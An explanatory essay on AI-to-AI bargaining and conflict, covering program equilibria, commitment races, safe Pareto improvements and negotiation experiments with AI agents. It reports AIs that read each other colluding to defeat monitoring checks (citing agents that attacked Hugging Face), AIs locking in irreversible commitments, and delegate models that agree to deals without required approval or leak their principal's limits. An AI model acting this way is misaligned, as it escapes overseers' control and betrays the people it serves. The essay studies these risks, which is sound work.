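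Here delegation does change the game. The ministers' aims are the same as before, but each gets 50 instead of 30, because programs can inspect each other in a way that ministers can't. The programs remove a cause of conflict without adding one, so the claim that AI conflict reduces to conflict between human principals could technically still hold. But if rivals can read one type of AI and not another, the choice of which type to use may determine whether there is a war. Work on making AIs readable would then reduce conflict directly.

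Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because the AIs still have to settle on one of many equilibria. Programs that attack unconditionally are also in equilibrium with each other. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game that minimum is 30. In one program equilibrium, therefore, A always keeps the peace and B attacks 40% of the time. A expects 30 and B expects 66, and A accepts this because B's program will attack for certain if A submits any other program.

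Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, since a single extra space in one copy would start a war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used the logic of provability to make cooperation less fragile. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later program of this type, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

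Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem's condition is therefore met, so the proof exists. An attacker also can't exploit DupocBot, as long as DupocBot's system of logic never proves anything false.

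A program can also simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof. To stop A from simulating B simulating A forever, each program can keep the peace without running a simulation with some small probability, and otherwise copy what the other does in the simulation. If that probability is 5%, an attacker expects 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 90 = 33, which is less than the 50 it would get from peace. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss that both can see.

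### Could AIs keep promises that states can't?

In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacks because A will soon be stronger and can't bind itself to leave B its share. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests two ways AIs might solve such problems. A's AI could let B inspect a copy of it until B is satisfied about what the AI has committed to. Or the two sides' AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them.

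Neither method works if A's minister can replace the AI next year, because B would then be relying on her word again. Being able to recall the AI protects A from its mistakes but gives B less reason to rely on its promises. One compromise would be an AI that A and B can switch off only by agreement. Two rivals might be reluctant to accept this, since either could then block the other from stopping a faulty system.

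Intent alignment might make the commitment problem worse. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that intent-aligned AIs will have incentives to break the law by default, which makes it harder for anyone to credibly promise today what they will do once they have AGI. For example, two leading nations might agree not to race to AGI and to share its economic benefits. If one nation gets AGI first and would rather keep the benefits, its intent-aligned AI will help it escape the agreement.

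Inspection could also help when one side has private information. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and only A knows which, but its AI can prove the true figure. If it is 0.9, A will prove it, so its opponent would take silence to mean 0.5 or less. A will therefore also prove a figure of 0.5, and its opponent can then infer 0.1 from silence. Clifton notes that this reasoning doesn't always work. A might be unable to prove its strength without revealing how a secret weapon works. In that case, the AIs could send copies of themselves to inspect each other and report back only the information needed for a deal.

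Clifton also gives several reasons this might not work. A state in a race may not want to spend time designing a more transparent AI. The first AIs capable of starting a war may be unable to design a more transparent successor. For very complex agents, running resource-intensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing they are to fight. Even partial success could backfire, because more states may make threats if threats become more believable.

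### Checking a rival's AI

In Tennenholtz's game, each program reads the exact program it will face. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says this approach faces "significant practical hurdles". A large language model is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and a rival could have all of them and still not know what the model would do in a crisis. Even Anthropic finds it hard to detect its own models' most worrying behaviour before release, and a foreign government would probably find it harder.

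Duclaux and colleagues accept that full access is unrealistic. In most practical settings, they write, an agent may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only that the same company made both. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when the programs have no information about each other and Tennenholtz's game when they have full information. In experiments with simple programs, cooperation increased with transparency.

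An inspection needn't be perfect to be useful. In the surprise-attack game, suppose A submits a program that looks peaceful but attacks. If B's inspection detects this, with probability *t*, both sides attack and A gets 30. Otherwise A gets 90. A expects 90 − 60*t*, which is no better than the 50 from peace once *t* is at least two thirds. However, an inspection that mistakes a peaceful program for one that will attack could start a war.

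Testing may not catch even two thirds of treacherous AIs. If an AI would attack in only one crisis in 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it. The trigger might also be something testers never think to try, such as a particular date, or a deadline like the ones that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's simulated crises.

B would also need to know that the AI it inspected is the one A deployed, since A could show B a peaceful model and deploy another.

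It may be more practical for the AIs to write short programs for the other side to read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where each player submits a program that can read its opponent's. B's experts could check every line of a two-hundred-line program, whichever AI wrote it. If a computer holds the money or goods in dispute, the program can carry out the deal by itself. A could use one to make a payment to B that A can't take back, which might be enough to avert a preventive war. But a program can't stop A's army from crossing the border unless the army takes orders from it.

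Making AIs transparent to each other also has a drawback. Developers often rely on one AI to check another, and Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent AIs colluding to defeat these checks. They mention the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, some of which ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. If A's and B's AIs could read each other well enough to avoid conflict, they could also make deals against their principals' wishes. Fully intent-aligned AIs wouldn't do this, but A and B would have to be confident that their AIs were aligned before making them transparent to each other.

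## Can two obedient AIs start a conflict that neither principal wanted?

Suppose A and B do have that confidence. Their AIs are faithful, can read each other's commitments and can bind themselves to a deal. The AIs still have to agree on one of the many splits between 30/70 and 70/30, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both ministers would rather accept a poor deal than go to war, but that doesn't guarantee their AIs will reach a deal.

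Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), compares the problem to the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so each was arguably aligned with human values in a broad sense. They came close to such a war anyway, though Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to it. He doubts that more intelligence would have removed the danger. A superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have needed compatible ideas about which deals were acceptable and which threats to believe, and he argues that bargaining skill does little to make those ideas compatible.

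The crisis ended in a deal, and people did all the bargaining. It shows that parties who dread a war can nearly start one, but not that AIs would be worse at avoiding it. Torges bases that second claim on the point that rival developers will probably build their AIs separately.

### Two reasonable standards

In the usual example, an even split is so obvious that both AIs would probably propose it. But suppose war still costs A 20 but costs B 40. War is then worth 30 to A and 10 to B, and both prefer any split that gives A between 30 and 90.

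A's AI might think a fair deal gives both sides the same gain over war. Peace saves 60 units, so each side should gain 30, which means 60 for A and 40 for B. B's AI might think the sides should split equally, 50 each, since they have equal claims and equal odds of winning. Both standards are reasonable, but if A's AI won't take less than 60 and B's won't take less than 50, they go to war.

B's AI has a reason to refuse 40 even though war is worth only 10. If it accepted anything better than war, A could offer it 11. Torges suggests that an AI might therefore be committed to rejecting unfair offers. Its developers might build in this commitment deliberately, or it might emerge because training rewarded it or because the AI learned to imitate people.

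People do have such standards, and the standards vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which Western students' average offers were usually 42–48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with players from other cultures, but Torges considers it weak because the studies don't seem to separate different standards from distrust of strangers.

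*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same problem in learning agents. In one of its games, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

Three standards that economists use lead to different choices here. Bach gives the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the most to whoever does worse. Tossing a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs.

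In another game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and some coins can only be collected by both agents together. Always taking these coins produces the highest total, but one agent gains more than the other. A more equal standard would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin for itself. An agent that aims for the highest total may treat this as cheating and punish it, even though the other agent is also trying to cooperate.

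Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms meant to produce cooperation failed in games like these when the agents could follow different standards. Agents that could switch between standards cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, because the more standards an agent will accept, the easier it is for a rival to insist on the one that suits the rival best. The experiments show that two agents can each be cooperative and still be incompatible, but they used simple agents in simple games, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen with advanced AIs.

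Two AIs could discuss which standard to use, but each standard favours somebody, so they might disagree about that too.

### Is it a bluff?

Torges's other incompatibility concerns prior beliefs, meaning how likely an AI thinks something is before it sees evidence about the particular case. In the usual example, where war is worth 30 to each side, A's AI might threaten to fight unless it gets 60.

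If B's AI gives in, B gets 40. If it refuses and A's AI was bluffing, they split the resource evenly and B gets 50. If it refuses and the threat was real, B gets 30. B's AI should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above 50%. An AI that initially assumes 60% of such threats are bluffs expects 42 from refusing, so it refuses, while one that initially assumes 40% expects 38 and gives in.

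Whether there is a war can thus depend on an assumption neither minister has thought about. Torges suggests that this assumption might come from the random numbers at the start of an AI's training, or from the opponents it happened to train against. Two AIs may keep their different assumptions even after seeing the same evidence, because a rival's past behaviour can fit several theories about what it will do in a new crisis.

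Two AIs may both reason well from what they know and still reach different views on bluffing, whereas an adviser that overrates a minister's army has made a mistake.

If B's AI could check whether A's AI was bound to fight, the two AIs would have nothing to disagree about. But threats are also more tempting to make when they are believable.

### Racing to commit

Suppose A's AI binds itself to demand 60 and proves this to B's AI, which hasn't yet committed to anything. B's AI can accept 40 or fight for an expected 30, so it accepts. Whoever commits first gets 60 and the other gets 40.

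Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that AIs could rush to make commitments as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He was concerned with agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores whether a rival's past malice caused its bad options, so it gives in to a bully who has already committed. This gives its rivals a reason to commit first and bully it. The agent can protect itself by committing before they do, but it may have to do so before it knows much about them.

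Kokotajlo called his claims vague and weakly held when he first posted them. A year later he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a simple case of a failed race. It imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each can check what the other has done, but only after a delay. Both lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

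In the 100-unit dispute, such a clash turns a choice of many acceptable settlements into a war worth 30 to each side.

This needn't be due to carelessness. Suppose each AI can lock in 60 or wait. An AI that waits accepts 40 if its rival has locked in, and gets an even split if the rival has also waited. Let *q* be the chance that the rival locks in. Then

- locking in is worth 60 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q* = 60 − 30*q*
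- waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 50 − 10*q*.

Locking in is better than waiting if *q* is below 0.5. If both AIs put *q* at 0.4, each expects 48 from locking in and 46 from waiting, so both lock in and they go to war.

Each AI was trying to serve its principal and chose the better option given what it believed. But if the ministers had reflected on the plan at deployment, they might have noticed that two AIs reasoning this way will always clash. Neither would then have approved the plan, so the war would be unendorsed.

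A's AI could instead promise to demand 60 unless it finds that B's has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that this may not help. If B's AI knows that A's will back down, it can safely lock in 60 itself. A's AI may foresee this and make its commitment unconditional. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding could help, but A and B would have to agree on the rule and make sure neither AI found a way around it.

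### Making the same demands with less at stake

Principals whose AIs might make incompatible demands could try to make the result less destructive. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) for principals who trust their delegates to bargain but can't predict how the delegates will act.

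In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army and demand the desert, or raise an army only to defend itself. If both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. The countries could instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and send only their leaders to make demands. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and the outcome is worth 1 to each country, but the countries tell their delegates to treat it as worth −3.

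The delegates now face the same choice as before, with the same numbers, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have started a war, they now cause only a harmless clash between leaders. Each country's instruction must depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could send its army against a rival that had none.

In the 100-unit dispute, the scheme could work like this:

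1. Each AI decides what to demand as if a clash would still lead to a war worth 30.
2. If the demands are compatible, the AIs make a deal, just as they would have done before.
3. If the demands clash, the AIs carry out a milder outcome worth 40 to each side. They might fight without their most destructive weapons, for example, so that each side loses 10 instead of 20.

DiGiovanni also suggests that the AIs could simulate the war and abide by the result. If the simulation used no resources, each side would expect 50. In either version, the AIs don't have to agree on what split is fair, and neither has to demand less than it otherwise would.

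The first step is essential. Suppose that without the scheme each AI locks in 60 half the time. Locking in and not locking in are then both worth 45 to each side, so neither AI has a reason to change. The demands clash a quarter of the time. If the AIs keep making the same demands but a clash is worth 40 to each side, each side's expected result rises to 47.5.

But suppose the AIs take the milder outcome into account when they choose their demands. Locking in is now worth 60 − 20*q*, while waiting is still worth 50 − 10*q*. Locking in is better unless the rival is certain to do it too, in which case the options are equal. So both AIs lock in every time, and each side gets 40.

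| | How often demands clash | Value of a clash to each side | Each side's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War if demands clash | 25% | 30 | 45 |
| Milder outcome, same demands | 25% | 40 | 47.5 |
| Milder outcome, bolder demands | 100% | 40 | 40 |

Making conflict less destructive has left both sides worse off than when they risked a real war, because they now have a conflict every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are plausible for delegates that follow instructions closely. It is less clear that an AI that knows a clash is harmless would still treat it as a war. DiGiovanni also discusses a gap that Oesterheld identified. Even if the scheme is better for everyone than the usual way of bargaining, a principal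 might prefer some third set of instructions to both.

### Selling a bet on the war

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to keep a clash costly for the bargainers without destroying anything. Before their AIs bargain, A and B sell an outsider a contract that pays 40 units if the AIs' demands clash. If they do, A and B don't fight. They take all 100 units, pay the outsider 40 and keep 30 each.

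A clash still leaves each side with 30, so the AIs have the same reasons to avoid one as before. An outsider who thinks there is a 25% chance of a clash should pay up to 10 for the contract. If the outsider pays 10 and A and B split it equally, each side's expected result rises from 45 to 50, which is what each would get if they always settled peacefully.

This works only if A and B make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer has no influence on the bargaining, and the price doesn't change what the AIs expect of each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price secret until the bargaining ends. Hostile states would probably have trouble finding a buyer who trusted them to pay, but the scheme shows that the threat of a loss can discipline bargainers even if carrying it out destroys nothing.

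Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often than earlier methods did, and increased the gains. But it tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since they could now argue about who should pay whom.

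### Threatening something worthless

A surrogate goal is another way to make threats less harmful. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's power stations unless A hands over some territory. A could design its AI to mind losing an empty tower slightly more than losing the power stations. If the tower is also slightly easier for B to destroy, B will threaten the tower instead. B still gets as much as before when A's AI gives in, but if the AI refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses only the tower.

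A's AI has to give in exactly as often as it would if B threatened the power stations. If it gives in less often, B will go back to threatening them. If it gives in more often, A becomes easier to exploit.

According to DiGiovanni, an AI can care about an empty tower without a broad change in its preferences. It can have a policy of responding to threats against the tower as if they were threats against the power stations. Although its principal doesn't care about the tower, the AI remains intent-aligned if the principal wants it to follow that policy.

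For surrogate goals to work, A may also have to adopt them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If A's ministers set their demands knowing that a failed negotiation will mean losing only a tower, they may ask for more. B would then have no reason to go along with the scheme.

DiGiovanni describes two tests that B might apply. Participation independence requires A to make the same demands whether or not B joins the scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that B wouldn't join. Suppose A's AI locks in 60 because it expects B to join, but would have asked for 50 if it had known B would refuse. It passes the first test, because its demand stays at 60 whatever B does, but it fails the second. Researchers don't yet know whether B should insist on both.

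### Would each side choose this?

A safe Pareto improvement benefits everyone once all sides adopt it, but each side still has to decide to do so. A might worry that accepting a milder fallback will encourage B to demand more. Or the two sides might insist on different fallbacks, creating a new version of the original dispute.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied when each side would adopt such an improvement out of self-interest. As in Tennenholtz's game, the players submit programs that can read each other. But here the players may have mistaken beliefs about which program the other will submit.

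In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Each principal has a favourite time, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to both, and not meeting is worth 0. Each assistant thinks the other is likely to give way to a firm demand, so both insist on their own principal's favourite and nobody meets. If the assistants had submitted programs that made the same demands but fell back on the third time when the demands clashed, each principal would have got 1.

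To avoid an argument over which fallback to use, each program can list a set of outcomes that it would accept, depending on how the other program makes its own list. The programs then choose an outcome that appears on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, players will always be willing to use programs that together guarantee each of them at least its worst payoff from any efficient deal. (A deal is efficient if no alternative would help one side without hurting the other.)

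The value of this guarantee depends on which deals are possible. If A and B can agree only on 60/40, 50/50 or 40/60, each is guaranteed at least 40, which is better than the 30 it would get from war. But if either side could surrender the whole resource, its worst efficient deal is worth 0, so the guarantee adds no protection beyond what war would give it. The guarantee is most useful against wars that both sides would find worse than complete surrender, which is how Torges describes the war the superpowers risked in 1962.

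The result also relies on demanding assumptions. The players know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time, and can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. They also believe that offering a fallback won't make the other side bargain harder.

This last assumption is doubtful. If A's program guarantees B 40 even when their demands clash, B loses nothing by always demanding 60. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with a similar objection, and accepts that the published program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to rivals who don't respond by bargaining harder, but he hasn't yet confirmed that this works. In July 2026 the researchers also edited an online summary of the result to weaken some strong statements about how plausible their assumptions are.

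DiGiovanni thinks the players may not have to commit at the same time, but he hasn't fully checked this either. Few governments will be able to read a rival's AI the way these players read each other's programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments the parties can verify afterwards, which may be more realistic.

### Can't the ministers just forbid war?

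A defender of the reduction claim might say these schemes are unnecessary, because if A's AI does what its principal wants, A's minister can order it to avoid war.

Suppose she orders her AI never to fight. If B's AI knows about the order, it can demand the whole resource, and A will get nothing. She might instead tell her AI to accept any deal that is better than war. B's AI can then offer 31 and keep 69. A would get 19 units less than from an even split, but that loss may be worth accepting if war would be catastrophic. If both ministers gave this order and stuck to it, there would be no war. But each could do better by withdrawing it and committing to a high demand, as long as the other didn't do the same.

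Torges doubts that developers would accept an AI that is so easy to exploit. And if an AI refuses some deals that are better than war, bargaining can fail.

The minister could secretly order her AI to bluff and then back down at the last moment. But B's AI will see the order if it can read A's AI. To keep the order secret, A would have to hide part of its AI from B, which would also make it harder for A's AI to prove that its promises were sincere.

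B's AI could compromise between always giving in and always fighting. When A's AI demands 60, B's AI could give in slightly less than two thirds of the time and fight otherwise. A would then expect slightly less than 50, so A's AI would do better to propose an even split. This policy discourages bold demands without making war certain when A's AI makes one.

But the policy works only if A's AI learns about it before committing. If A's AI has already locked in 60, perhaps because it expected B's AI to give in, the two sides will go to war at least a third of the time. The policy also requires B's AI to have chosen a sensible baseline. If each AI thinks its own side deserves 60, each may see the other's demand as an attempt to exploit its side.

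### People make bad commitments too

A better defense of the reduction claim is that none of these problems is unique to AI. Human leaders also make rash threats, mistake real threats for bluffs and disagree about what is fair. They also have their own versions of safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

He also warns that people can prevent AIs from using such schemes. In one of his examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to protect against misalignment. A war then wipes out humanity, so the AI can no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal, which might have made later threats less destructive. The developers could have avoided this problem by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't consult anyone.

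Humans can make this mistake without AI, so the reply is right that bargaining failure isn't new. But the reduction claim also requires that AIs add no important cause of conflict. A minister who demands 60 and then learns that B has done the same can usually back down, with some damage to her reputation. An AI that has locked in its demand can't back down, and its principal may have wanted this to make its threats more believable. An AI's sense of fairness may also depend on an accident of training rather than on its principal's own sense of fairness.

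In the 60% case, the principals' aims and military strength stay the same. If the AIs lock in their demands without a fallback, each side gets 30. If they have agreed on the milder war, each gets 40, and if they honour the result of a simulated war, which does no damage, each expects 50. One can still trace these differences to the people who designed the AIs, but those people would have needed technical knowledge to choose well.

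It is much less certain how often such cases would occur. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He thinks research is still worthwhile because that outcome isn't overwhelmingly likely and a conflict could cause enormous losses.

He proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. His agenda also includes theoretical work on when rivals would adopt these schemes, and preparation for AIs to take over some of the research. So far, he and his colleagues have found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation, though this evidence is anecdotal.

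DiGiovanni wants to correct only clear mistakes, because broader changes to how models bargain could have harmful side effects. For instance, training a model to be more accommodating might make it easier to exploit. One of his suggestions that would be easier to carry out is to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in models' training data.

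## In today's experiments, does the person or the model shape the bargain?

Researchers have had AIs haggle for people over bicycles, books and supply contracts, and MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals. Nobody has had two states' AIs bargain over territory to see whether they fight, but these commercial bargains can test part of the reduction claim. If an AI only passes on what its principal wants, results should vary with the principal and hardly change when a different model bargains. If design matters, results should change with the model even when the principal and the instructions stay the same.

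A better price for one side is weak evidence by itself against the reduction claim. Good lawyers get better terms than bad ones, and a defender of the claim can accept that the same is true of AIs. The claim is about conflict, so the more relevant measures are how often talks fail and how much value the two sides waste before they agree.

### Different people, same model

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, studied a marketplace where people write prompts (the instructions a model works from) and AI agents then negotiate for them. Although everyone used the same model, results varied more than they do when people negotiate with each other, as *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) notes. Who wrote an agent's prompt mattered at least as much as the information and code that the agents shared. The writers' gender and personality helped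 explain the results, even though the agents had no access to either.

This looks like good evidence that the principal shapes the bargain, but people passed on more than their wishes. Imas and colleagues found that they differed a lot in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their aims. Some effects of gender and personality were also the reverse of those seen when people negotiate in person. Suppose a minister bargains well face to face but writes vague instructions, and her AI gets a poor deal. The result comes from how she wrote the instructions rather than what she wanted, and she would have done better by negotiating herself. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), an economy of agents "inherits, transforms, and may even amplify" the differences between people, whereas agents would only inherit them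 if the reduction claim were exactly right.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents that negotiated in a round-robin tournament. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, count 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and describe prompting strategy as a main influence on the results. Principles from research on human negotiation still mattered, though the agents also used tactics that people don't.

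Here too, the entrants differed mostly in skill, since they were all trying to win. A contest between prompts also can't show how much a better model would have changed the results.

### Same people, different models

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees. In the run that the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

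Anthropic ran the market four times, with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In those mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The model could also make a large difference to the price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

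The table compares the effect of the model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) |
| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) | +$0.95, allowing for asking prices (*p* = 0.275) |
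| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) |

The median item sold for $12, so a couple of dollars is a substantial difference. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions.

The model's effect seems real, but its size relative to the effect of aggressive instructions is less certain. Judging from the *p*-value, aggressive instructions could plausibly have changed the chance of a sale by anywhere from −8 to +18 percentage points, a range that includes the model's estimated effect. They might also have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose whether to be aggressive, and those who did may have had different things to sell.

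People's preferences did affect prices through the amounts they asked for. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Principals gained little from wanting their agents to sound tougher if they didn't also ask for more money.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so that researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order. That is typically about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with about 22 from guessing.

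Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It says the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

When a model knows less about its principal, it also has more to decide for itself. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes a test in which a Search Engine Journal writer gave three Claude models the same 20 products and asked each to buy coffee beans, with no other guidance. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured a dark roast with many reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50. The test involved no bargaining, but the choice of model could also affect the result when a minister tells her AI to get a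 fair deal without saying what she thinks is fair.

### Same goal, different models

Because people's instructions differ, giving every model the same goal is a cleaner way to measure the model's effect. Liang and Xu did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In each of 9,840 negotiations, an AI buyer knew how much demand there would be for a product, and an AI seller didn't. They took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu compared the results with the game's equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs sensibly and does as well as it can given those beliefs.

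The AIs reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before counting the cost of delay, captured 95.4% of the value available to buyer and seller together. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When each round of delay reduced the value of a deal, the delay wasted 21–34% of the available value. Liang and Xu treat that cost as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay costs real firms. The delay is still the closest thing to conflict in their results, because both sides lose value that an earlier deal would have saved.

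In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable models made an even more basic mistake by accepting contracts that gave one side a loss. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. In the dispute over 100 units, the equivalent mistake would be A's AI accepting 25 when war is worth 30 to A.

So one kind of design flaw disappeared as models became more capable, as defenders of the reduction claim would expect. But differences between developers remained. When copies of a model bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the best models from different developers bargained, changing which model was the seller shifted the split by 7–18 percentage points. Although nobody had asked it to be generous to buyers, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the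 other developers' models, while Google's best model kept 48%.

### Telling the agent to be patient

The discount factors in the prompt had the biggest influence on who got what. A discount factor is the share of a deal's value left after one more round, and each AI knew both sides' factors. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can tell her agent that she is more patient than she is.

A classic model of bargaining by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why this is tempting. Two sides with no secrets take turns making offers, and their discount factors are *d*1 and *d*2. The side that makes the first offer gets

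(1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1 × *d*2).

If both factors are 0.9, the first side gets about 53%. If that side's agent bargains as though its factor were 0.95, and the other side believes this, the share rises to about 69%. If both agents do this, the share falls back to about 51%.

Exaggerating patience to the AI is strategic delegation again, like hiring a manager who cares about sales. In Rubinstein's model the sides agree at once, so no value is lost to delay. But the AIs in the experiment took about three rounds, and if a principal's true discount factor is 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 19% less to her than the same deal in the first. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the AIs took even longer. Two principals who each exaggerate their patience might therefore get the same shares as before but take longer to agree.

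In the experiment, patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the AIs divided the gains. Capability, the level of demand and who moved first accounted for the rest. This breakdown did not include differences between developers. The result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions mattered less than models.

But the share of variation a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary each factor. Suppose that changing the model moves a price by $3, and switching from very gentle to very tough instructions moves it by $6. With equal numbers in each group, the variances are (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 for the model and (6 ÷ 2)² = 9 for the instructions, so instructions explain 80% of the total. If the researchers had used two milder instructions that moved the price by only $2, the variance from instructions would be 1, and the model would explain 69%.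 Both figures would be correct, so whether the person or the model matters more depends on which people, instructions and models are compared.

A defender of the reduction claim can attribute a patience setting to the principal, but changing that setting changes the result even when the principal's goals stay the same.

### Agents that give away their principal's limit

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) studied markets where both shoppers and merchants use AI agents. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the agents differed greatly in skill, so people who delegate to them are playing "an inherently imbalanced game". Liang and Xu report that the study also warns of anomalous behaviour and losses.

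A model may get a low price because it haggles poorly or because of something closer to betrayal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tried to separate these by testing 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) against the legal duties of human agents. The models handled refunds, medical bills, rent deposits and private sales. Each model had a limit it must never go below, a range of offers it could accept only after asking, and private facts to protect. In 30% of situations, the simulated principal raised her limit partway through. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal existed, so the right choice was to walk away.

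Depending on the model, between 6% and 75% of negotiations ended correctly without breaching a duty of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty. In 2–23% of negotiations, models breached a duty by failing to consult, either agreeing to something or sharing a protected document without the required approval. Models also revealed the principal's limit in 2–80% of negotiations.

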